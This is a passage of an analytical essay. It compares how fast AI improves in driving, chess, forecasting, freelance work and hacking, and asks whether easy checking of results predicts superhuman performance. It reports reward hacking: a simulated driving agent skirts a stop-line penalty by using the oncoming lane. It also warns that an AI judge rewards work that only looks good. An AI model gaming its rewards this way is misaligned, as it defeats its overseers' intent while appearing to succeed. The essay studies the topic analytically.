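Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. If the chance of a failure in any mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a car fails less often than people do, set F to the human rate and find the distance at which a car that bad would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

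(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, which makes n about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. More common events require far less driving. In the table, the rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments come from the city streets where Waymo drives, and the other rates are national.

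| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 21 | 14 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Crash that sets off an airbag | 161 | 1.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A fleet therefore needs only about 1/150 as much driving to settle the airbag comparison as the one for deaths. In 2015, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, which was too few even for the airbag comparison.

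These distances assume a perfect record. A single death would raise the first figure to about 435 million miles. Small improvements are harder still to confirm. For a car with failure rate r and a human rate h, Kalra and Paddock give the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence:

n = r × (2.49 / (h − r))²

If the car's death rate is 20% below the human rate, n is more than 11 billion miles. Detecting a 20% reduction in airbag crashes takes about 77 million miles. The formula is unreliable when it predicts only a few failures. For a death rate 80% below the human rate, an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles.

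*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that the calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, and evidence from that stage should count. The post still accepts that strong safety claims are hard to prove.

The human benchmark can also change. The US traffic death rate had fallen for decades, and Kalra and Paddock thought it might keep falling. But according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the target would be 224 million miles instead of 275 million.

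### From desert races to driverless taxis

In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a prize for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle got further than eight miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six finished a 60-mile course through mock city streets with other traffic.

Google started its self-driving project in 2009. Around the time of Kalra and Paddock's report, Inverse's *Google, Tesla Rack Up the Miles* described predictions that autonomous cars would be ready for the public in four, seven or ten years. The four-year prediction came true only in Phoenix, where Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service in 2020. Waymo expanded the service to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. But no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, according to the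 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Much of the delay is due to how reliable a self-driving car has to be. Finishing a 60-mile course shows that a car can sometimes drive 60 miles. People drive about 10,000 times as far between crashes that set off an airbag, so a car that failed every 60 miles would have to double its distance between failures about 13 times to match them.

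METR estimates that Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which a driver must supervise, doubled its distance between disengagements about every 20 months. At that pace, 13 doublings would take about 22 years. At the four-month doubling time METR has seen in software, they would take less than four and a half years. Automating driving has been slow both because it demands very high reliability and, if Tesla is typical, because reliability has grown slowly.

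A disengagement occurs when the system stops driving or a person takes over. METR took the average distance between disengagements, gave city and highway driving equal weight, and converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 and 60 miles an hour. It then multiplied the time by ln 2, or about 0.69, because a system that fails at random once an hour on average has a 50% chance of lasting 42 minutes.

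The data come from a website that combines surveys with two tracking apps, so they cover only owners who choose to take part. Owners may also use the system only where they expect it to work well. Some disengagements are not failures, since a driver may take over out of impatience. METR worries more that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the figures needed to compare them. The 20-month estimate is therefore based on one company's customers and may be a poor guide to the best driverless cars.

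### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The intervals in the table allow for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for errors in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from people | Reduction | 95% interval |
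|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag set off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, so even zero deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard.

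The size of the reduction depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72, and 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

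An IIHS study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), helps explain the difference. It found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. A careful driver has less control over being hit from behind.

Researchers at IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, dealt with the reporting problem differently. During the years studied, companies had to report even minor incidents, while human drivers often didn't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read each company report and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 59% to 75%.

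In both comparisons, Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but the results for San Francisco differ. IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The comparisons cover different years and outcomes, and Waymo also weights its human benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most. That weighted benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times the one for Phoenix. If it is too high, the 90% figure overstates Waymo's advantage, though Waymo's San Francisco rate is still 66% below the human rate in Phoenix. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human one, based on a small sample.

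### How far the comparison can be trusted

The adjustment for unreported human crashes does not explain the result. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises its human injury benchmark to compensate. Without this adjustment, Waymo would be comparing nearly all of its own crashes with only the human crashes reported to the police, and the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

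Empty cars are another possible source of bias. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel with no one inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags also go off in empty Waymos, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as crashes that caused an injury.

The choice of roads is a more serious limit. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in cities with no appreciable snow. During the IIHS study period, Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Comparing the cars with people on similar streets is fair for those streets, but it gives no crash rate for anywhere else.

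Remote workers also help Waymo's cars, which can request information about a scene when they encounter something unusual. Waymo cites an independent audit that found this service in line with good industry practice, but doesn't report on its safety page how often the cars use it. The crash rates therefore don't show how well the cars would do without remote help.

The benchmark covers all drivers, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock cite alcohol as a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so there is no crash rate for them. A study of insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for recent models, so newer cars alone can't explain the difference.

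Other companies' records are much harder to interpret. The IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles, 10 involving Zoox vehicles and 10 involving those of smaller operators, some with a person supervising. None of these companies publishes its driverless mileage, so the counts can't be converted to crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares types of crash across every company that files federal reports, but this can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people. The IIHS rates cover only Waymo, so they exclude Tesla, which is also testing driverless cars.

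### Self-play in simulated traffic

Simulation can supply the failures that are rare on real roads, because a simulated crash hurts nobody. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving program at Apple without any examples of human driving. Copies of the program drove together in simulated streets, so the traffic improved as the program did. One computer with eight graphics chips simulated 42 years of driving every hour. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres (about a billion miles), nearly four times Waymo's driverless total.

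The program beat earlier systems on three driving benchmarks. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. That is about three times as far as people in Waymo's cities drive between airbag crashes, but the program shared the road with copies of itself, which drive in ways it can predict. It also did well among human drivers in recorded traffic, though we can't tell from a recording how those drivers would have reacted to it.

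Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to put it in a real car. On three sets of simulated routes, the program of theirs that was better at avoiding collisions hit other vehicles about as rarely as Apple's did, but it scored only 17 to 29 out of 100 overall, while Apple's scored 92 to 99. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Apple's, and this program had only 57 years of simulated experience.

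Some of the program's failures came from its rewards. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. The program sometimes drove around the line in the oncoming lane, which broke a more important rule without incurring a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others arose because the test defined a violation differently from the training simulator. The program also had no reward for obeying stop signs, and generally stopped only when another vehicle was coming.

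Other problems came from simplified physics. In early experiments, cars took sharp bends faster than any real tyre would allow, so Sisask and colleagues had to add a limit on grip. The programs also made no meaningful progress in the test simulator until training included random variation in how strongly a car responds to steering and acceleration. Even then, the simulator left out much of the difficulty of driving. It gave the programs the positions of nearby objects, which a real car has to work out from its sensors, and its pedestrians followed fixed paths whatever the cars did.

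Human drivers are harder to simulate than grip. Driving resembles Diplomacy more than chess, because a driver has to predict what other people will do and behave in ways they can predict. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies the gap between self-play and human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using programs trained by self-play on real roads. In Sisask and colleagues' tests, their program sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming one, and both braked and stayed stopped. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) combines self-play with a little human driving data, much as human games helped programs learn the conventions of Diplomacy.

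Self-play may not be the reason these programs drive well. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training one car in simulated traffic with training in which the same program also drove up to ten of the other vehicles. The self-play versions had no consistent advantage, even though they trained for twice as many updates. Most of the benefit may come from practising millions of dangerous situations with automatic rewards, regardless of what controls the other cars.

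### Better than the average driver, in some places

AI driving has not plateaued. Getting from the first desert race to a public driverless service took about 16 years, and Waymo's cars now crash far less than the average driver in the places where they operate. Most of the wait came before the cars reached human level, because they were not yet reliable enough to drive without a person.

The step from parity with human drivers to a large lead looks sudden, partly because no company wants to remove the driver from a car that is only as safe as an average person. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a comparison over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles that already found 80% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. The cars probably passed parity earlier, during supervised testing, when they had driven too few miles to show it.

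The 82% that Waymo reports now is close to that early 80%, but this is weak evidence that progress has stalled, because the service has moved into new cities, its method of comparison has changed, and the total mixes old software with new. Waymo also has less room to improve than the human crash rate suggests. If it eliminated every injury crash except the 88 rear-end collisions, the reduction would rise only to 91%, and many of those collisions will continue as long as people drive the cars behind.

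Nobody knows whether Waymo has surpassed the best human drivers, and crash records may never be enough to tell. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles. At the average rate in Waymo's cities, that person would have a 38% chance of never being in an airbag crash. A lifetime without such a crash is therefore too little evidence to tell an exceptional driver from a lucky average one. In chess, a few hundred games are enough to identify a grandmaster.

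Slow feedback also makes further progress hard to confirm. Suppose Waymo wanted to show from crash records alone that new software lowers its rate of serious-injury crashes, which so far is three in 271 million miles. By the rule that n is about 3/F, the new version would have to drive another 271 million miles without such a crash. Waymo relies on simulation and other tests to approve new software, so the quality of its judgement depends on the quality of those tests.

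A self-driving car can also have a low crash rate without being able to drive everywhere a person can. Someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car in Norway in January, drive slowly and usually arrive. A robotaxi service can refuse that trip without hurting its safety record. To measure this broader ability, researchers would have to take a random sample of the trips people make, including those on snow, mountain roads and farm tracks, and count how many the car completes safely without human help.

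## Which features predict overshoot: the domains compared

Chess ratings can pick out the best player alive, but crash records can't pick out the best driver. Any comparison across fields therefore mixes firm figures with guesses, and the result depends partly on how one fills the gaps. The table below follows these rules:

- The best-measured task stands for each field, so chess represents games and ImageNet represents perception.
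- Crossing times and leads refer to the best people. Where nobody has compared AI with them, the entry is "unknown".
- Checking is cheap if a computer can mark an attempt at a new problem within a minute, without relying on anyone's opinion of the right answer.
- Self-play counts if a system can practise against copies of itself in a simulation exact enough for the skill to carry over to the real task.
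- Human examples are abundant if developers can collect more than a million.
- Room means how far above the best person a score could go.
- The reliability needed is high if a system that failed once in a thousand attempts would be unusable.

A question mark flags an entry that a reasonable person could fill in differently.

| | Chess | Image recognition | Translation | Programming contests | Driving |
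|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing time | About 40 years | 3 to 8 years (?) | Unfinished after 8 years (?) | About 4.5 years | Unknown |
| Lead over the best people | 676 Elo points in 2020 | None (?) | None (?) | 8,300 points to 4,300 in one final (?) | Unknown |
| Cost of checking | Cheap: under a second | Costly: a person labels each new picture (?) | Costly: about 90 seconds of a rater's time | Cheap: seconds | Costly: about 1.9 million miles without an airbag crash |
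| Self-play | Yes | No | No | No | No (?) |
| Human examples | Abundant: recorded games | Abundant: labelled pictures | Abundant: paired sentences | Abundant: published code | Abundant, but with few crashes (?) |
| Room above the best person | Large | About 3 points at most | Small (?) | Large (?) | Unknown |
| Reliability needed | Low | Low | Low (?) | Low | High |

Even the firm entries have caveats. AI Impacts points out that top chess players learn from programs, so the highest human rating is probably higher than it would have been without them. The two figures for images come from two tests that give different dates for when AI matched trained people.

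AI has a clear lead over the best people in chess and programming contests, the two fields where results are easy to check. Ease of checking doesn't explain crossing times, which differ about ninefold between the two, probably because AI succeeded at programming contests using general methods that didn't exist for most of the history of computer chess.

Using the table to predict overshoot in other fields requires assuming that people can judge the features before they know the outcome, that the features cause the difference in outcomes, and that the pattern holds in those fields.

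### Judging the features in advance

Whether image recognition is an exception depends on what counts as easy to verify. A computer can instantly mark a system's guesses against ImageNet's answer key, so the task qualifies under Wei's definition. That would make image recognition a field with easy checks and no lead over the best people. The stricter rule avoids this exception by excluding answer keys that record people's opinions. There is a good reason to exclude them, since a system scored against such a key gets no credit for being right when the labellers were wrong. But the results were already known, which makes it easier to justify a rule that fits them.

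It is even harder to judge early how far systems could surpass the best person. Researchers learned that ImageNet left little room for this by relabelling its pictures, years after systems had matched trained people on the original contest. For translation, the estimate still depends on what raters notice.

The features are also of little use for predicting when overshoot will happen, since AI was slow to master both Stratego and formal proof even though results in both are easy to check. At most, the features indicate where overshoot is possible.

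### Why five fields can't isolate a cause

Cheap checking, self-play and abundant examples are three yes-or-no features, which gives 2³ = 8 possible combinations. A complete rule for predicting overshoot would assign a yes or no to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The five fields fall into only three combinations:

- chess has all three features
- programming contests have cheap checking and abundant examples
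- the other three fields have only abundant examples

That leaves five combinations untested, so 2⁵ = 32 rules fit the table perfectly. Even if every field had a different combination and a known outcome, eight rules would still fit.

A perfect match can also happen by chance. If we exclude driving, whose outcome is unknown, AI leads the best people in two of the four remaining fields. A feature assigned at random to two of those four would match that pattern one time in six. Someone who tried five unrelated features of this kind would have a 60% chance of finding at least one match.

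Leaving out one field at a time shows which conclusions depend on a single case:

- Without chess, the link between cheap checking and overshoot rests on programming contests alone, where AI's clear lead over the best people dates only from July 2026.
- Without programming contests, cheap checking and self-play have identical entries, so the table can't tell them apart.
- Without translation, each remaining field with costly checks has a doubtful or unknown outcome.
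- Without image recognition, the dispute over answer keys disappears, and with it the only possible exception to the cheap-checking rule.
- Without driving, the table has no field that needs high reliability. The other comparisons stay the same.

Two conclusions hold whichever domain is left out of the comparison: overshoot doesn't require self-play, and abundant examples are not enough to produce it. Programming contests support the first, as do the chess programs that had passed every human player before AlphaZero existed. Image recognition and translation support the second, but both fields have little room above the best people, which alone could explain why AI has no lead there. Chess provides better evidence for the second, because networks that only imitated amateurs' games stayed far below master strength despite having plenty of room to improve.

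Dropping domains from the comparison doesn't separate the effect of easy checking from that of room to improve beyond human level, because the two occur together. Chess and programming contests have both, while image recognition and translation have neither. Comparisons within a field are more useful because they hold more things constant. The most informative is Greenblatt's estimate that the same models have a time horizon about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results they can check themselves.

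### Growth rates in more fields

In July 2025, METR compared the growth of time horizons on existing tests from several fields. For software, contest mathematics and science questions, 50% horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's driving system improved much more slowly. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, so it found no plateau.

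The effort of checking results doesn't explain why computer use lagged, since programs grade those tests too. Poor mouse control may be a better explanation. *OSWorld*, the paper that introduced one of the tests, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures examined. At one doubling every four months, a gap of 40 to 100 times is about two years of progress. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on part of a later version of OSWorld (*Claude Fable 5.2*), so the lag seems to have been temporary.

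Driving had the slowest feedback and the slowest growth, which fits the hypothesis that AI improves faster where its work is easy to check, but it is only one field. Almost everything else in the comparison was easy to score. METR notes that this makes it easier to improve benchmark results through reinforcement learning, and that people may build benchmarks where they already expect progress. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these tests mostly leave out. The absence of plateaus is therefore much weaker evidence about other work than about tasks that suit benchmarks.

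Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress has sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and checking how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. A separate straight line for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models, described all three best. These measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI suggests that those fields were natural targets for reinforcement learning because answers can be checked automatically.

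The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This doesn't fit well with the hypothesis that easy checking speeds up progress, because a computer scores that test too. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their training on such conditions. If so, an easy check speeds up progress only when developers train with it or something similar. The data are limited, though, because they include only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other three measures did accelerate, but we can't tell how much of that was due to checking, because models began to use more computing power per answer at about the same time as developers increased reinforcement learning.

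Models have also improved at tasks that people have to judge. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of over 6,000 text-based tasks from American jobs. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% in summer 2025. The gains were gradual and spread across many tasks. If models improved much faster on work that is easy to check, there should have been sharp jumps in some areas and little movement in others. But the study included only text tasks that language models could attempt, and its projections to 2030 are for work of "minimally sufficient quality", so it is more relevant to how models reach competence than to whether they overshoot human level.

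### Rival explanations

#### Investment

Companies may work hardest on what pays best. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) estimates that the United States has 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of around $70,000. Measured by jobs times median pay, the software market is about nine times as large.

Money alone is a poor predictor, however. A cheap Stratego program succeeded where DeepMind's expensive one had failed, and progress in driving was slow even with Google's resources. The effects of investment and easy checking are also hard to separate, because easy checks may attract money as well as make it more productive. Epoch AI adds that companies struggle to improve writing when they can't measure its quality.

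#### Computing power

More computing power helps in every field, so it explains AI's improvement over time better than it explains the differences between fields. It can't explain why the same model, using the same amount of computing power, does better at some tasks than others. It may still matter in combination with checking, because extra attempts help most when a system can find out which ones succeeded, as o1 could at the informatics olympiad.

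#### Room above human level

Limited room for improvement and the difficulty of checking results explain equally well why AI has no lead over people in image recognition and translation. Draughts helps to separate the two explanations. Its results are easy to check, and programs passed the best people even though perfect play sets a fixed limit. Limited room therefore caps the size of a lead without necessarily preventing one.

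The opposite case would be a field where AI has plenty of room to surpass people and its results are hard to check, and where it has stayed close to the level of the best people for many years. The difficulty of checking would then be the more likely cause of the plateau. None of the five fields clearly fits that description.

#### Transfer from checkable tasks

Training a model on tasks that a computer can check might also improve its work on tasks that a computer can't check. If this effect is strong, it matters less how hard it is to check work in a particular field.

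Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this with small language models. They trained copies of the same model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. Some copies were rewarded when their final answers to mathematics problems matched a key. Others were rewarded by a *reward model*, a separate network trained on human preferences to score whole responses. The table shows percentages for a model with 4 billion parameters. MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, and the other two tests cover open-ended requests.

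| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics problems with known answers substantially improved a model's responses to open-ended requests, but the gains soon levelled off. This training produced 45% of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2 that training on conversation did, and 71% of the improvement on Arena-Hard. A model that other researchers trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from a range of subjects, had almost the same scores, 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

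Training on conversation also improved mathematics performance, almost as much as training on mathematics did. The advantage of using an answer key was clearest on AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, which fits the idea that reliable checks matter most near the limit of a system's ability.

The models were small, and another AI model judged the open-ended responses. The experiment shows that ability can spread from checkable tasks to others, but not whether the spread would carry a system past the best people, because none of these models came close to them.

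### Forecasting world events

Predicting elections, wars and interest rates is a useful test of whether the pattern extends, because it separates two things that can make answers hard to check. Forecasts can be scored without relying on anyone's opinion, but the outcome may not be known for months. Developers can avoid the wait by training on past questions, as long as the model hasn't already seen what happened. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses reinforcement learning for this task because detailed examples of correct forecasting are hard to obtain.

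Forecasts can be scored objectively, but the scores are noisy. Researchers often use the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 65% is worse than one of 70%, but it scores better the 30% of the time that the event doesn't happen. The better forecast leads by an average of only 0.05² = 0.0025 per question, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.046. The expected lead would reach statistical significance only after about 1,300 independent questions of this kind. A proof checker gives a much clearer signal on each attempt.

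AI forecasters have improved quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI programs with a team of ten professional forecasters in tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. A score of zero means the teams were level, and a negative score means the AI team did worse. The AI team scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap was far too small to be significant. Individually, four of the ten professionals still did better than every program.

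Results on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with superforecasters, are similar but more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated the remaining gap at about a year of progress and extrapolated that AI would reach parity in November 2026. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its own system's results were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters'. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably reached parity.

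The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for the different questions, and it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally do better in teams. The objection is weaker against the Metaculus results, where the human team is current.

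Another problem is that an AI system could match excellent forecasters on prediction-market questions mostly by copying the market price. ForecastBench gives some systems the current price, and Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had reliably beaten the price after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median forecast hadn't either.

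AI has matched professional forecasters too recently for this to count as a plateau. If it stays level with them for several more years, that will count against the hypothesis that easy checking predicts overshoot, unless nobody can reduce the remaining uncertainty. Averaging human and AI forecasts is one way to test this. If the average clearly beat both, it would still be possible to forecast better than the best humans, and unpredictable events could not fully explain the stall.

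### Freelance projects and other work that people judge

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test of the hypothesis that easy checking predicts overshoot, because the time needed for checking was recorded before AI made much progress. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and product designs. For each project, three people decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. Each judge takes 11.4 minutes on average, so the three together take about 34 minutes. NVIDIA's programming work used 1,024 attempts for one step of reinforcement learning. Judging that many attempts with these panels would take about 580 hours of the judges' time.

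Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this probably makes the verdicts look more reliable than they are. Almost every project failed, and two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

Progress was fast, although the cheap-checking hypothesis would have predicted slow progress on this evidence. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, a 27-fold increase in the odds of success over 13 months.

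Part of the increase came from better test conditions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) note that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Later agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised their work. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with more time and better software, so better models must account for much of the later rise.

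AI has gone further on other work that people judge. In GDPval, an OpenAI test, experts compare AI's work with a professional's on self-contained tasks from 44 occupations. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 the judges preferred the best model's work in 60% of comparisons and called another 14% ties. So AI can approach human level quickly, or do better than a typical professional on some tasks, even when its work isn't easy to check. Neither GDPval nor the index compares AI with the best people in each occupation. On the index, the best model scores 41.3%, so it still falls short of the freelancer on most projects.

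A weaker version of the hypothesis might still hold, because some parts of a freelance project are easy to check. In the original tests, 35.7% of the AI's submissions were incomplete, 17.6% included corrupted files, and 45.6% were of poor quality (some had several faults). A program can detect a file that won't open, or a video that lasts eight seconds when the client asked for eight minutes, though checking whether a logo is attractive is harder to automate. Early gains may have come from removing the obvious faults.

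AI can't yet reliably check the rest. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on earlier models. For GPT-5.5, the judge approved 17.9% of projects when people approved 6.25%, so at least 65% of its approvals were wrong. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it submitted was crude and untextured. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have seen this, but the AI judge wasn't good enough at operating the software. Training an AI against such a judge would reward it for making poor work look good.

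The index also leaves out much of the work that is slowest to check. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects whose success takes time to measure, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that involves dealing with a client, such as tutoring. The index therefore doesn't measure how quickly AI improves at either.

If easy checking matters mainly for the final gains, progress on the index should slow as more of the remaining failures are matters of taste, and AI should linger near the level of an ordinary freelancer. The judges can already rate a submission above the professional's. If they did so routinely, even against work by the best designers and animators, the hypothesis would lose most of its support.

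## What the features imply for hacking, AI research, biology and persuasion

Discussions of dangerous AI often focus on four capabilities: hacking, AI research, biology and persuasion. Each involves more than one task. In hacking, for example, someone looking for a flaw in a program learns within seconds whether an attempt worked, but someone hiding in a company's network may not learn for months whether the defenders have noticed. So the features that separate chess from driving are easier to apply to parts of each capability than to the whole. The waits in the table are rough estimates.

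| Work | What checks an attempt | Wait for a verdict | What the features predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in software | A computer, using a copy of the program | Seconds to minutes | Large overshoot possible |
| Staying unnoticed in a defended network | The defenders' reaction | Hours to months | Slower progress |
| Making AI code run faster | Timing it and comparing outputs | Minutes to hours | Overshoot possible |
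| Choosing what AI research to do | Large experiments | Weeks to years | Slower progress |
| Answering biology questions | An answer key written by experts | Under a second | Expert level, then a limit set by the key |
| Doing laboratory work | The experiment | Days to weeks | Slower progress |
| Changing people's minds | Surveys of those people | Minutes each, but thousands of people | A modest lead |

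### Hacking

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended, such as reading private files. A person or an AI can look for one by trying unusual inputs on a private copy of the program. They can restart the copy after every attempt and run thousands of copies at once, and whether an attempt worked doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Developers have published huge amounts of code, along with descriptions of flaws they have fixed. It's probably also possible to do much better than the best person, because large programs contain more code than anyone could read closely. This part of hacking is much like a programming contest, so verifier's law implies that AI should overshoot people at it.

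The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

AISI also estimates a time horizon for hacking, using an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend, according to ITPro's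 *AI is getting better at security*.

These measurements show rapid progress and no plateau, as the features predict, but they don't show how AI compares with the best hackers. AISI describes its test suite as narrow and says the horizons apply only to similar tasks. Because of the token limit, the measurements may also understate what an attacker could achieve by paying for more attempts.

Better evidence of overshoot comes from cryptography. In autumn 2026, Google DeepMind's agents, guided by human experts, took only weeks to find two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old method of protecting and signing messages (Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*). One allows attackers to get around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking keys in bulk. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about further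 weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep models from helping to develop new attacks.

Specialists have studied RSA since the 1970s, so finding something they had missed is overshoot, though only in a narrow area and with expert guidance. Cryptography also suits AI better than guessing passwords does, because a researcher can start with a weakened version of an encryption method, such as one with a much shorter key, and work up. An AI can learn from those partial successes before it can solve the full problem.

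#### Operating without being noticed

Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. An intruder in a defended network may have to take many further steps, and any of them could alert the defenders. If each of n steps has a probability q of giving the intruder away, and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing unnoticed is

(1 − q)ⁿ

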